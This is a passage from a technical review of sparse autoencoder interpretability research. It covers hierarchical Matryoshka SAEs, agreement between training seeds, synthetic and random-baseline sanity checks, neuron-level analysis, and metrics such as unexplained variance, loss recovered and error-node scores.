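where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. In their main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose a latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and a latent for the name "Lily" is in the last group. In an ordinary SAE, the general latent could stop firing on "Lily" without increasing the reconstruction error, because the specific one could supply the missing direction. Here, the four smaller dictionaries don't contain the "Lily" latent. If the female direction has strength 1, each of them would have a squared error of 1, so absorption would add 4 to the loss on that input.

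Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a general latent with no such exceptions, along with specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

On Gemma-2-2B, they compared their SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs, a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents instead of the number for each input. These were the results with an average of 40 active latents.

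| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. The loss of two percentage points in variance explained seems acceptable, and this is another case where the dictionary with worse entries scores better on the usual measure. Wide ordinary dictionaries may sometimes recover their general latents without this change, as Peng and colleagues found for first letters in embedding models.

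Both absorption and splitting were measured on first letters, so it is less certain how well Matryoshka SAEs reduce them for concepts such as deception, where the boundary between general and specific is unclear. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same first-letter tests for a later hierarchical design. The protection also depends on how the latents are grouped. Two latents in the same group always appear in the same nested dictionaries, so the nested loss doesn't stop one from absorbing part of the other. Nesting also adds no latents, so it doesn't help with concepts too rare to get one.

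### The same data with another seed

SAE training starts from random weights. If an SAE finds the model's real concepts, those weights should have little effect on the dictionary it learns, and at first this seemed to be true. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found far less agreement. Because latents have no natural order, the researchers first paired them up with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder patterns and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

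By this definition, two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%, although they were trained on exactly the same data in the same order.

The strict pairing does not explain the low figures, since matching each latent to its nearest neighbour gave almost the same result. The SAE's type and width matter more. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, which also agreed more across seeds in Paulo and Belrose's tests. Overlap fell as dictionaries got wider and as more latents were active, and it rose with longer training. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, so some of the agreement among those dictionaries may come from their starting weights.

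Latents without a partner were harder to describe on average, but many had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments inside longer words. Someone studying legal text with that other SAE might never learn that the model distinguishes these abbreviations.

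Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, varying only the SAEs' starting weights. With so many runs, they could estimate how likely each latent is to reappear in another run. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares their main setting, TopK with 64 active latents, with three others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold for firing.

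| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE was the most reproducible but explained the least, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a dictionary. But a more stable dictionary doesn't always explain much less. JumpReLU explained almost as much as TopK with 64 active latents and had about a third as many unstable latents.

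### More data and better estimates of strength

Short training is one source of disagreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. A BatchTopK SAE shared 2.2% of the reference's latents at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million, although its reconstruction was already very close to the reference's by 25 million. ReLU SAEs started at 28.4% and reached 47.3%.

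These figures may make the short runs look more consistent than they are. In two of three published examples, the paired latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. Pairing alone is also weak evidence that two latents share a meaning. One pair with moderate similarity matched a latent for medical terms such as cancer with one for mathematical expressions and code.

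More data does not remove the disagreement completely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. The theorem in *Diminishing Returns* helps explain this plateau. It guarantees that a run on a fraction of the data converges to the same latents as the full run, but only if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same latents. If either condition fails, extra data can't fix it.

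In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to improve how the dictionary is trained. An ordinary encoder estimates all the strengths in one pass, and training then adjusts the directions to fit those rough estimates. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. It holds the directions fixed and searches, for each activation, for the strengths that best balance reconstruction against sparsity. It then re-estimates the strengths of the chosen latents without the sparsity penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. Finally, it updates the directions, with a penalty on latents that fire together and point in similar directions.

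Across two image models and two small language models, matched ConSDL directions had an average similarity of 0.84 between seeds. That is 17.6% above the average of six other methods but only 1.9% above the best of them. The gain was larger for the strengths, which had a correlation of 0.78 between seeds, 13.3% above the best alternative. Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder, which also refined its estimates, had not improved agreement on Pythia-160M.

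Duplicate latents can also raise the similarity score. Without the penalty on similar directions, ConSDL's average similarity on CLIP, an image-text model, rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were near-copies of others, compared with only one with the penalty. Choi and colleagues also found that ConSDL latents formed clusters of nearly the same relative sizes in each run on CLIP, with a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs. The low Matryoshka correlation supports a warning in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that nesting keeps early latents general but does not guarantee the same latents in every run.

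ConSDL takes more computation than an ordinary SAE, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold for a dictionary with millions of latents.

### Arbitrary latents or different samples

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful decomposition, not a universal list of the features a model uses. Low overlap between runs is not enough to establish this, because a model might have far more concepts than a dictionary has latents, with each run finding a different selection. In that case, combining several runs would fill gaps, whereas on Paulo and Belrose's view it would mostly add redundant descriptions.

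Simulations show that an SAE can fail to find the correct dictionary even when one exists. Choi and colleagues generated data from known dictionaries and trained SAEs of the correct width. The directions found by a TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones when there were 3,072 equally common concepts, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288, which is little higher than the average for unrelated directions. SAEs trained with different seeds also agreed less as accuracy fell, although each dataset had a single correct dictionary.

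Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If each run were a random sample in which every concept had the same 42% chance of being found, a latent from one run would be missing from all eight others only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, of the time. So either some concepts are much harder to find than others, or many of these latents correspond to nothing in particular. Latents that fired more often were generally more likely to recur, which fits the first explanation, but some latents without a match in other runs also fired often, and rarity can't explain why they didn't recur.

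Two runs can also cover the same region of activation space but divide it differently. For example, one run might have three latents in a plane, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another has three in the same plane at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can reconstruct every point in the plane. But each latent is 60° from its nearest neighbors in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the two runs share no latents at a threshold of 0.7.

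In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than stable ones, and that the main dimensions of the unstable latents in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. In a simulation, they placed 20 concepts in one plane and 80 others in general positions. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The simulation shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in a real model.

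Stitching between seeds would help tell these cases apart. A researcher could take a latent from one run that has no match in the other and add it to the other run's dictionary. If reconstruction error decreases on inputs where the latent fires, that dictionary was missing something. If the error increases, the dictionary probably already expressed the same information in other directions. A second test is to pool many runs and see whether the number of distinct latents levels off, as it should if they come from a finite set. Researchers could also use the overlap between runs to estimate how many concepts remain unseen, but such estimates need strong assumptions.

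Neither test shows that the model uses a latent. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, which more than made up for the unstable ones firing less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to both reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Most unstable latents therefore seem unimportant on average, but an average over ordinary text could hide a few that matter a great deal on rare inputs, such as requests about nerve agents.

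As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any latents were stable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Stable latents in the trained model therefore reflect something the model learned, but a convincing description of a latent is not enough to show that the latent reflects learning.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief retraining, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Selecting for stability makes the dictionary more reproducible but could make omissions worse, because it removes a rare concept that gets a latent in only one run out of twenty.

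Agreement between seeds also can't show which level of detail is right. An ordinary ReLU SAE on CLIP had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five with similar directions, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Each method might produce the same latents in every run. Choosing between the two levels of detail would require testing whether the network uses bubbles and bottle necks separately.

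Checking dictionaries for a known family of concepts, such as the London boroughs, is a more direct test than matching directions. Researchers could train several dictionaries on the same model with different seeds and record which boroughs have latents in each. If each dictionary had latents for a random 60% of the boroughs, independently of the others, two dictionaries together would cover about 84% and three about 94%. If the same boroughs were missing every time, they would probably be too rare in the training text, and more seeds would not help.

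## Tests against known answers and simple baselines

Researchers can measure how much of a known list a dictionary covers, for example by counting how many London boroughs have a latent. But they have no complete list of what a language model represents, because training adjusts the model's weights to predict text without recording the concepts those weights come to encode. They therefore can't calculate what share of the total a dictionary has found.

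Researchers can test dictionaries on artificial activations or narrow tasks where they already know the concepts. They can also check whether a dictionary scores better than one with random parts, since a score that both achieve is poor evidence about the model. Or they can study the network's own neurons instead of using a learned dictionary.

### Artificial activations

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations with 100 entries by adding up random directions from a set of 3,200, about 20 at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, so each dictionary had exactly enough latents to represent every true direction. For each true direction, they measured its similarity to the closest latent.

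When all 3,200 concepts were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 concepts, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance.

In a more realistic version, concept frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to about 1 in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, yet all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent.

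A dictionary can miss a large share of the concepts and still cover most of the concept occurrences on a typical input. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. If TopK found exactly the most common concepts, each concept it missed would occur on fewer than 1 input in 1,100.

According to the allocation argument, rare concepts are left out because there are too few latents. Here there was a latent for every concept, so a shortage can't explain the result.

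Choi and colleagues found that TopK failed in simulations once there were enough concepts. They used larger activations, with 768 entries and about 60 active concepts, and varied the number of concepts and how unequal their frequencies were. The table shows the average similarity between true and learned directions for TopK and a ReLU SAE when all concepts were equally common.

| True concepts | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
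|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

TopK did best in Korznikov and colleagues' test, but here it fell behind the older ReLU design as the number of concepts grew. ConSDL, which searches for the best strengths on each input, recovered the concepts almost perfectly in all 16 settings. So the activations contained enough information to identify the concepts, but the ordinary SAEs did not extract it.

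A dictionary with the right directions can still lead to a wrong description of a particular input. With 3,072 concepts, the concept strengths from the ReLU SAE's encoder correlated at 0.83 with the true strengths. Recalculating them by search, with the same directions, raised the correlation to 0.98. With 12,288 concepts, where most of the directions were wrong, the search made almost no difference.

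The exact percentages probably don't carry over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues' test has one active concept for every 5 dimensions, while Choi and colleagues' has one for every 13. One of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had one active latent for every 14 dimensions. Their artificial test may therefore have more active concepts per dimension than a real activation, though nobody knows how many concepts a real activation contains. But real concepts also form hierarchies and curves, which neither test includes.

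Korznikov and colleagues also tried SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated concepts. TopK again did best, with average similarities of 0.64 and 0.83 at two sparsity settings, while the other types ranged from 0.31 to 0.50. But this advantage did not carry over to real activations, where TopK SAEs with random parts stayed competitive with fully trained ones. Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which artificial setting is closest to reality. Templeton and colleagues found the same bias towards common concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, so that result does seem to carry over to real models.

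### Games and sentences with known variables

A model trained on records of board games provides some known answers to test an interpretation against, because the moves so far determine facts such as "there is a knight on F3". *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) describes a test of this kind by Karvonen and colleagues, who compared an SAE's latents with the state of the board and with simple strategic configurations.

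The answer key covers the whole board, but the model may represent the board differently. If the model represents "my piece" and "my opponent's piece" instead of white and black, a dictionary that captures this perfectly will score badly against a key written in colours. Makelov and colleagues raise this concern about answer keys that people choose for their own convenience.

They used a task that researchers had already traced through GPT-2 Small. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". The relevant parts of the network depend on three variables: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the names first appear. For each value of each variable, Makelov and colleagues computed a direction from labelled sentences:

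u(other name = Anna) = mean(x | other name is Anna) − mean(x)

The average activation plus one direction for the value of each variable approximates any activation in the task. Changing a name from Anna to Mary means subtracting the Anna direction and adding the Mary direction. This supervised dictionary serves as a standard for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's latents don't need to match it one for one, but they should support the same predictions and edits, so the test doesn't measure what fraction of the concepts an SAE recovers.

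Standard ReLU SAEs trained on sentences from the task preserved the model's performance but were poor for editing. TopK SAEs trained on task sentences, with three active latents, came close to the supervised dictionary when the researchers could remove one latent and add another. SAEs trained on web text did worse on both tests, although many of their latents matched a variable or combination of variables with an F1 score above 0.8. A dictionary can therefore have latents that are easy to interpret and still lose much of what the model needs to perform the task.

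A successful edit can also be misleading. With about 100,000 latents, an SAE could have one for every combination of names and order. Swapping one of these latents for another could change just one name in the sentence, but only by replacing the rest of the reconstruction too. So Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed.

### Dictionaries with random parts

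Few behaviors are as well understood as the names task. For real activations without an answer key, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B while keeping part of each dictionary random. They did this in three ways:

- A frozen decoder keeps the latents' directions at random values, so training can only change when and how strongly each latent fires.
- A frozen encoder compares the activation with random patterns, so training can only change each latent's threshold and direction.
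- A soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active. Probing measures how well the single best latent detects a labelled concept, such as the sentiment or language of a text. Guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, researchers swap latents to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

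| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe 200 latents from each dictionary. A second copy of the model used each description to distinguish 50 passages that activated the latent from 50 random passages that did not. Latents from the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average, and those from the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

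The close matches on interpretability and editing thus come from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions are only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point also has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can orient freely. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could raise a latent's similarity to a real concept from 0.02 to about 0.6. By comparison, the "short" latent in the absorption study carried first-letter information with a similarity of only 0.12.

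Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of pointing exactly at a given concept, but a latent can be useful without doing so. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still leaves a free component of length 0.31. Under that limit, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

The editing score also makes weak dictionaries look better than they are. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others, which averages to 0.5. One frozen dictionary for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only 0.05 above the score for doing nothing, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is 0.22 above it. In the other two layers tested, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly be used to distinguish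 good dictionaries from useless ones.

Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training the three random versions alongside any new type of SAE.

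They also found that ordinary training moves the directions little at first. After 10% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 82% of the variance, close to its final 86%, while many of its directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting points. This may be one reason SAEs trained with different seeds overlap so little.

### Readable latents without learned concepts

A latent with a random pattern can be interpretable because texts on similar subjects tend to produce similar activations. The pattern will fit some group of texts better than the rest by chance, so a latent that fires only on the texts that fit best will pick out part of that group. For example, one frozen-encoder or soft-frozen latent fired on expressions about future events and deadlines.

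The usual interpretability test can give a description a high score even when the latent misses most instances of what is described. Suppose a latent fires on one in ten mentions of deadlines and on nothing else. The description "deadlines" is then correct for all 50 passages that activate the latent. If one of the 50 random passages mentions a deadline and the latent doesn't fire on it, the description is wrong only there, so it scores 0.99 even though the latent misses 90% of deadline mentions.

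Readable latents appear even when the whole network is random, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports false findings from several interpretability methods, including SAEs, on networks with random weights. It compares them to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

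A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still produces similar activations for the same word in similar contexts. An SAE can pick up those regularities, and a person will recognize them. A readable latent is therefore evidence that the text contains a pattern and that the activations preserve it, but much weaker evidence that the model learned the concept, and no evidence that later layers use it. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives, such as a random network.

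Latents can match even human-written labels by chance. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched the latents of SAEs for two image models to labels such as the pattern on a bird's belly. Even untrained SAEs matched the labels better as their dictionaries grew.

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that matches a concept by chance. Suppose 5 of 100 bird photographs show a striped belly, and each latent fires on 5 photographs chosen at random. A latent that fires on at least 3 of the 5 striped birds has an F1 score of at least 0.6. The chance that at least one latent does this is about 7% with 128 latents and about 91% with 4,096.

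To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. For CLIP, one of the image models, the advantage over the untrained SAE on bird photographs peaked at only 512 latents for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka, compared with 2,048 for TopK. All three scored well below linear probes trained on the original activations, so the activations contained information about the labels that the matched latents did not capture.

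Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain belly into a striped one, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. Untrained SAEs scored almost zero. TopK's score on this test peaked early and then fell sharply as its dictionary grew, while its match with the labels kept improving. Some of the matches in the larger dictionaries were probably based on things that tend to appear with the attribute.

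This test is better evidence than a readable description, because a latent has to change with the concept when everything else stays the same. But the test changes the photograph, not the activation, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the latent's direction.

### The network's own neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems because the network itself computes with them. In a language model, each neuron in a feedforward layer multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. These contributions add up to the layer's output, so this description has no error, unlike an SAE's reconstruction.

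An October 2023 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The case against using neurons as units of interpretation is based on examples like this, and the article concludes that neurons are not natural units for people trying to understand a network.

Arora and colleagues tested neurons on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should follow "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. Circuits built from SAE latents were not smaller.

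Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used the coordinates of the feedforward layer's output, where the network has already mixed the neurons' contributions. Circuits made from those coordinates needed about 100 times as many units.

Arora and colleagues then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found neurons for steps such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing just one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions. Unlike a readable description, these interventions are direct evidence that the model uses the neurons.

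Cammarata argues that most neurons are also easy to understand individually. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he treated a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He argues that neurons often start by detecting one pattern and then come to detect related ones, so their functions can look unrelated. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself".

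In Cammarata's experiments with image models, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts instead of combining unrelated concepts in one neuron. A single neuron might respond to all cars, while a larger network has neurons for many specific kinds. If this also holds for language models, a dictionary that lists specific kinds of car could describe distinctions that a small model does not make.

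Shone and Dunlap add that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. Someone looking for a single neuron for the fact would probably not find one, even though the network stores it in readable parts.

### What a neuron's name still borrows

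A neuron's name still has to come from outside the network. Arora and colleagues used a language model to write 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, then chose among them by how well each predicted the neuron's activity. Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron's output with the J-lens, which identifies tokens the neuron promotes, such as "John". A concept that no single token expresses would be harder to recognize this way.

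People also choose which neurons to include. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a large estimated effect, and Arora and colleagues selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The simplified explanation omits the other 234, although the network's own basis has an entry for each. Arora and colleagues sorted the 23 into six groups that match the steps found in an earlier study of another model. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Changing the "state" group did not change the model's top answer.

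Whether a neuron has one function depends on what counts as one function. Cammarata acknowledges that his 90% figure depends on such choices and on how much weak activations count. One neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool used only the preceding text, and in many of those cases the next word was "boat".

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few selected groups of neurons called experts. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison has the same weakness as the deadline example. A stricter test looked at the range where the neuron is strongly active and replaced its activations there with values predicted from the description. This restored 73% of the performance that could be recovered after removing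 the neuron, so the description still missed about a quarter of the neuron's contribution in that range.

The same team found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models and found a less encouraging trend. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold.

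Nobody can read that many neurons one at a time, and Arora and colleagues consider even their much smaller circuits too large to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) choose neurons for safety work using the neurons' descriptions, J-lens readings and most strongly activating passages. If nobody thinks to search for a concept, or the descriptions express it badly, the explanation will omit the neurons that represent it.

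## Measurements of what a dictionary leaves unexplained

Researchers can study an SAE's residual without knowing which concepts are in it. They can summarize it in several ways, but each can give a good score even when the SAE's dictionary is missing an important concept.

### Unexplained variance

The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that returns the average for every input scores 1. FVU takes little compute, needs no labels and works well for comparing dictionaries on the same layer and text. Its main weakness is that each direction counts in proportion to its variance, which is why the useless dictionary won in the (3, 4, 2) example.

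In many language models a single direction dominates the score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few tokens. In the middle layers of ten models, between 70 and 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

FVU = w · FVU(main direction) + (1 − w) · FVU(other directions)

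SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so that direction adds almost nothing to the total unexplained variance. The unexplained fraction in the other directions is multiplied by their share of the total variance, 1 − w. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained.

Leaving out the first token of each text sometimes helps. It cut the main direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen. Computing FVU without the main direction is safer. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations with this direction removed, then added it back. This lowered the error in the other directions by 33.9% in Qwen but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models tested, so the main direction hides most of the omission but is not its main cause.

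The same direction distorts a common way of ranking latents, which is to remove each one and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. Suppose the main direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (100, 0). Two latents pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 62.5, reconstruct it exactly because their second entries cancel. Removing one latent leaves a second entry of size 37.5 that the activation did not have. The predictions get much worse, so both latents rank high even though neither stands for a concept. In five models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

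A dictionary can also have a very low FVU without having learned anything about the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active latent, because it could have a latent for every possible direction.

A dictionary with a worse FVU can preserve the model's predictions better. *ReSAE* (2026) describes an SAE variant for replacing several layers at once. The variant explained less variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level, but it damaged the predictions less when the researchers replaced four layers of Pythia-1.4B, reconstructing each from its original activation.

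### Damage to predictions

Loss recovered measures that damage. Researchers run the model three times on the same text: normally, with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and with zeros in its place. If the prediction losses are L, L̂ and L₀, then

loss recovered = (L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses this formula. Using zeros as the reference point greatly affects the score. If the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with reconstructions is 3.2 and the loss with zeros is 13.0, the dictionary recovers 9.8/10, or 98%. If the reference is instead the average activation, with a loss of 5.0, the same dictionary recovers 1.8/2, or 90%.

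Deleting a layer's whole activation ruins a language model, so nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison, as both dictionaries did in the refusal study. Makelov and colleagues argue for comparing reconstructions with the average activation instead. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores based on different reference points.

Gao and colleagues proposed a more demanding measure, based on how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and substituted its reconstructions for the activations at one layer. Loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss was that expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

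Late in training, a small improvement in loss takes a lot of compute, so this result doesn't mean the dictionary lacked 90% of GPT-4's concepts. If the reducible part of the loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, an exponent chosen only for illustration, a model with a tenth of the compute would have a reducible loss just 12% higher. The comparison also requires a series of smaller models trained in the same way, which outside researchers rarely have.

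Both measures average over ordinary text. Suppose a behaviour matters on one token in 10,000, and the dictionary destroys it, raising the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, which is easy to miss.

Whether a residual appears to do more damage than its size would suggest depends on the comparison. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, recount that Gurnee found SAE errors more harmful than random changes of equal size. The gap disappeared in later work that compared SAE errors with a more realistic change, in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Changes in random directions seem to affect models unusually little, so random noise is a poor control for the effect of a residual.

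### Error nodes

A circuit graph traces how parts of a network contribute to a particular output. Marks and colleagues built such graphs from SAE latents. The latents don't add up to the real activations, so researchers include error nodes to carry the difference. Shi and colleagues report that about 100 latents explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. But removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the explanation still depended on a large uninterpreted part.

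*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) replaces a model's feedforward layers with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict a layer's output from its input. The resulting replacement model has more readable parts. Adding error nodes makes its output identical to the original model's, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only on the input for which the researchers computed the errors. Because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss, a perfect match is no evidence that the transcoders' latents explain anything.

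Two scores measure how much a graph relies on its error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that travels along paths without an error node. The completeness score is the share of incoming influence, measured over single steps, that doesn't come from error nodes. Shi and colleagues report the results for an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, arranged in two ways.

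| Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | 3.7 |
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.3 |

Latents in the cross-layer version can write to several later layers, so paths are shorter and have fewer chances to pass through an error node. If every step has roughly the same chance of avoiding one, a score of 0.37 over 3.7 steps implies a chance of about 76% per step. At that rate, cutting the path to 2.3 steps would raise the score to 0.54 without any improvement in the latents. Much of the gain may therefore come from the shorter paths.

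Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the models differ, and sometimes the definitions do too. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calculates both scores for a compressed graph and counts only the latents that its method has sorted into groups, so an ungrouped latent lowers the scores just as an error does.

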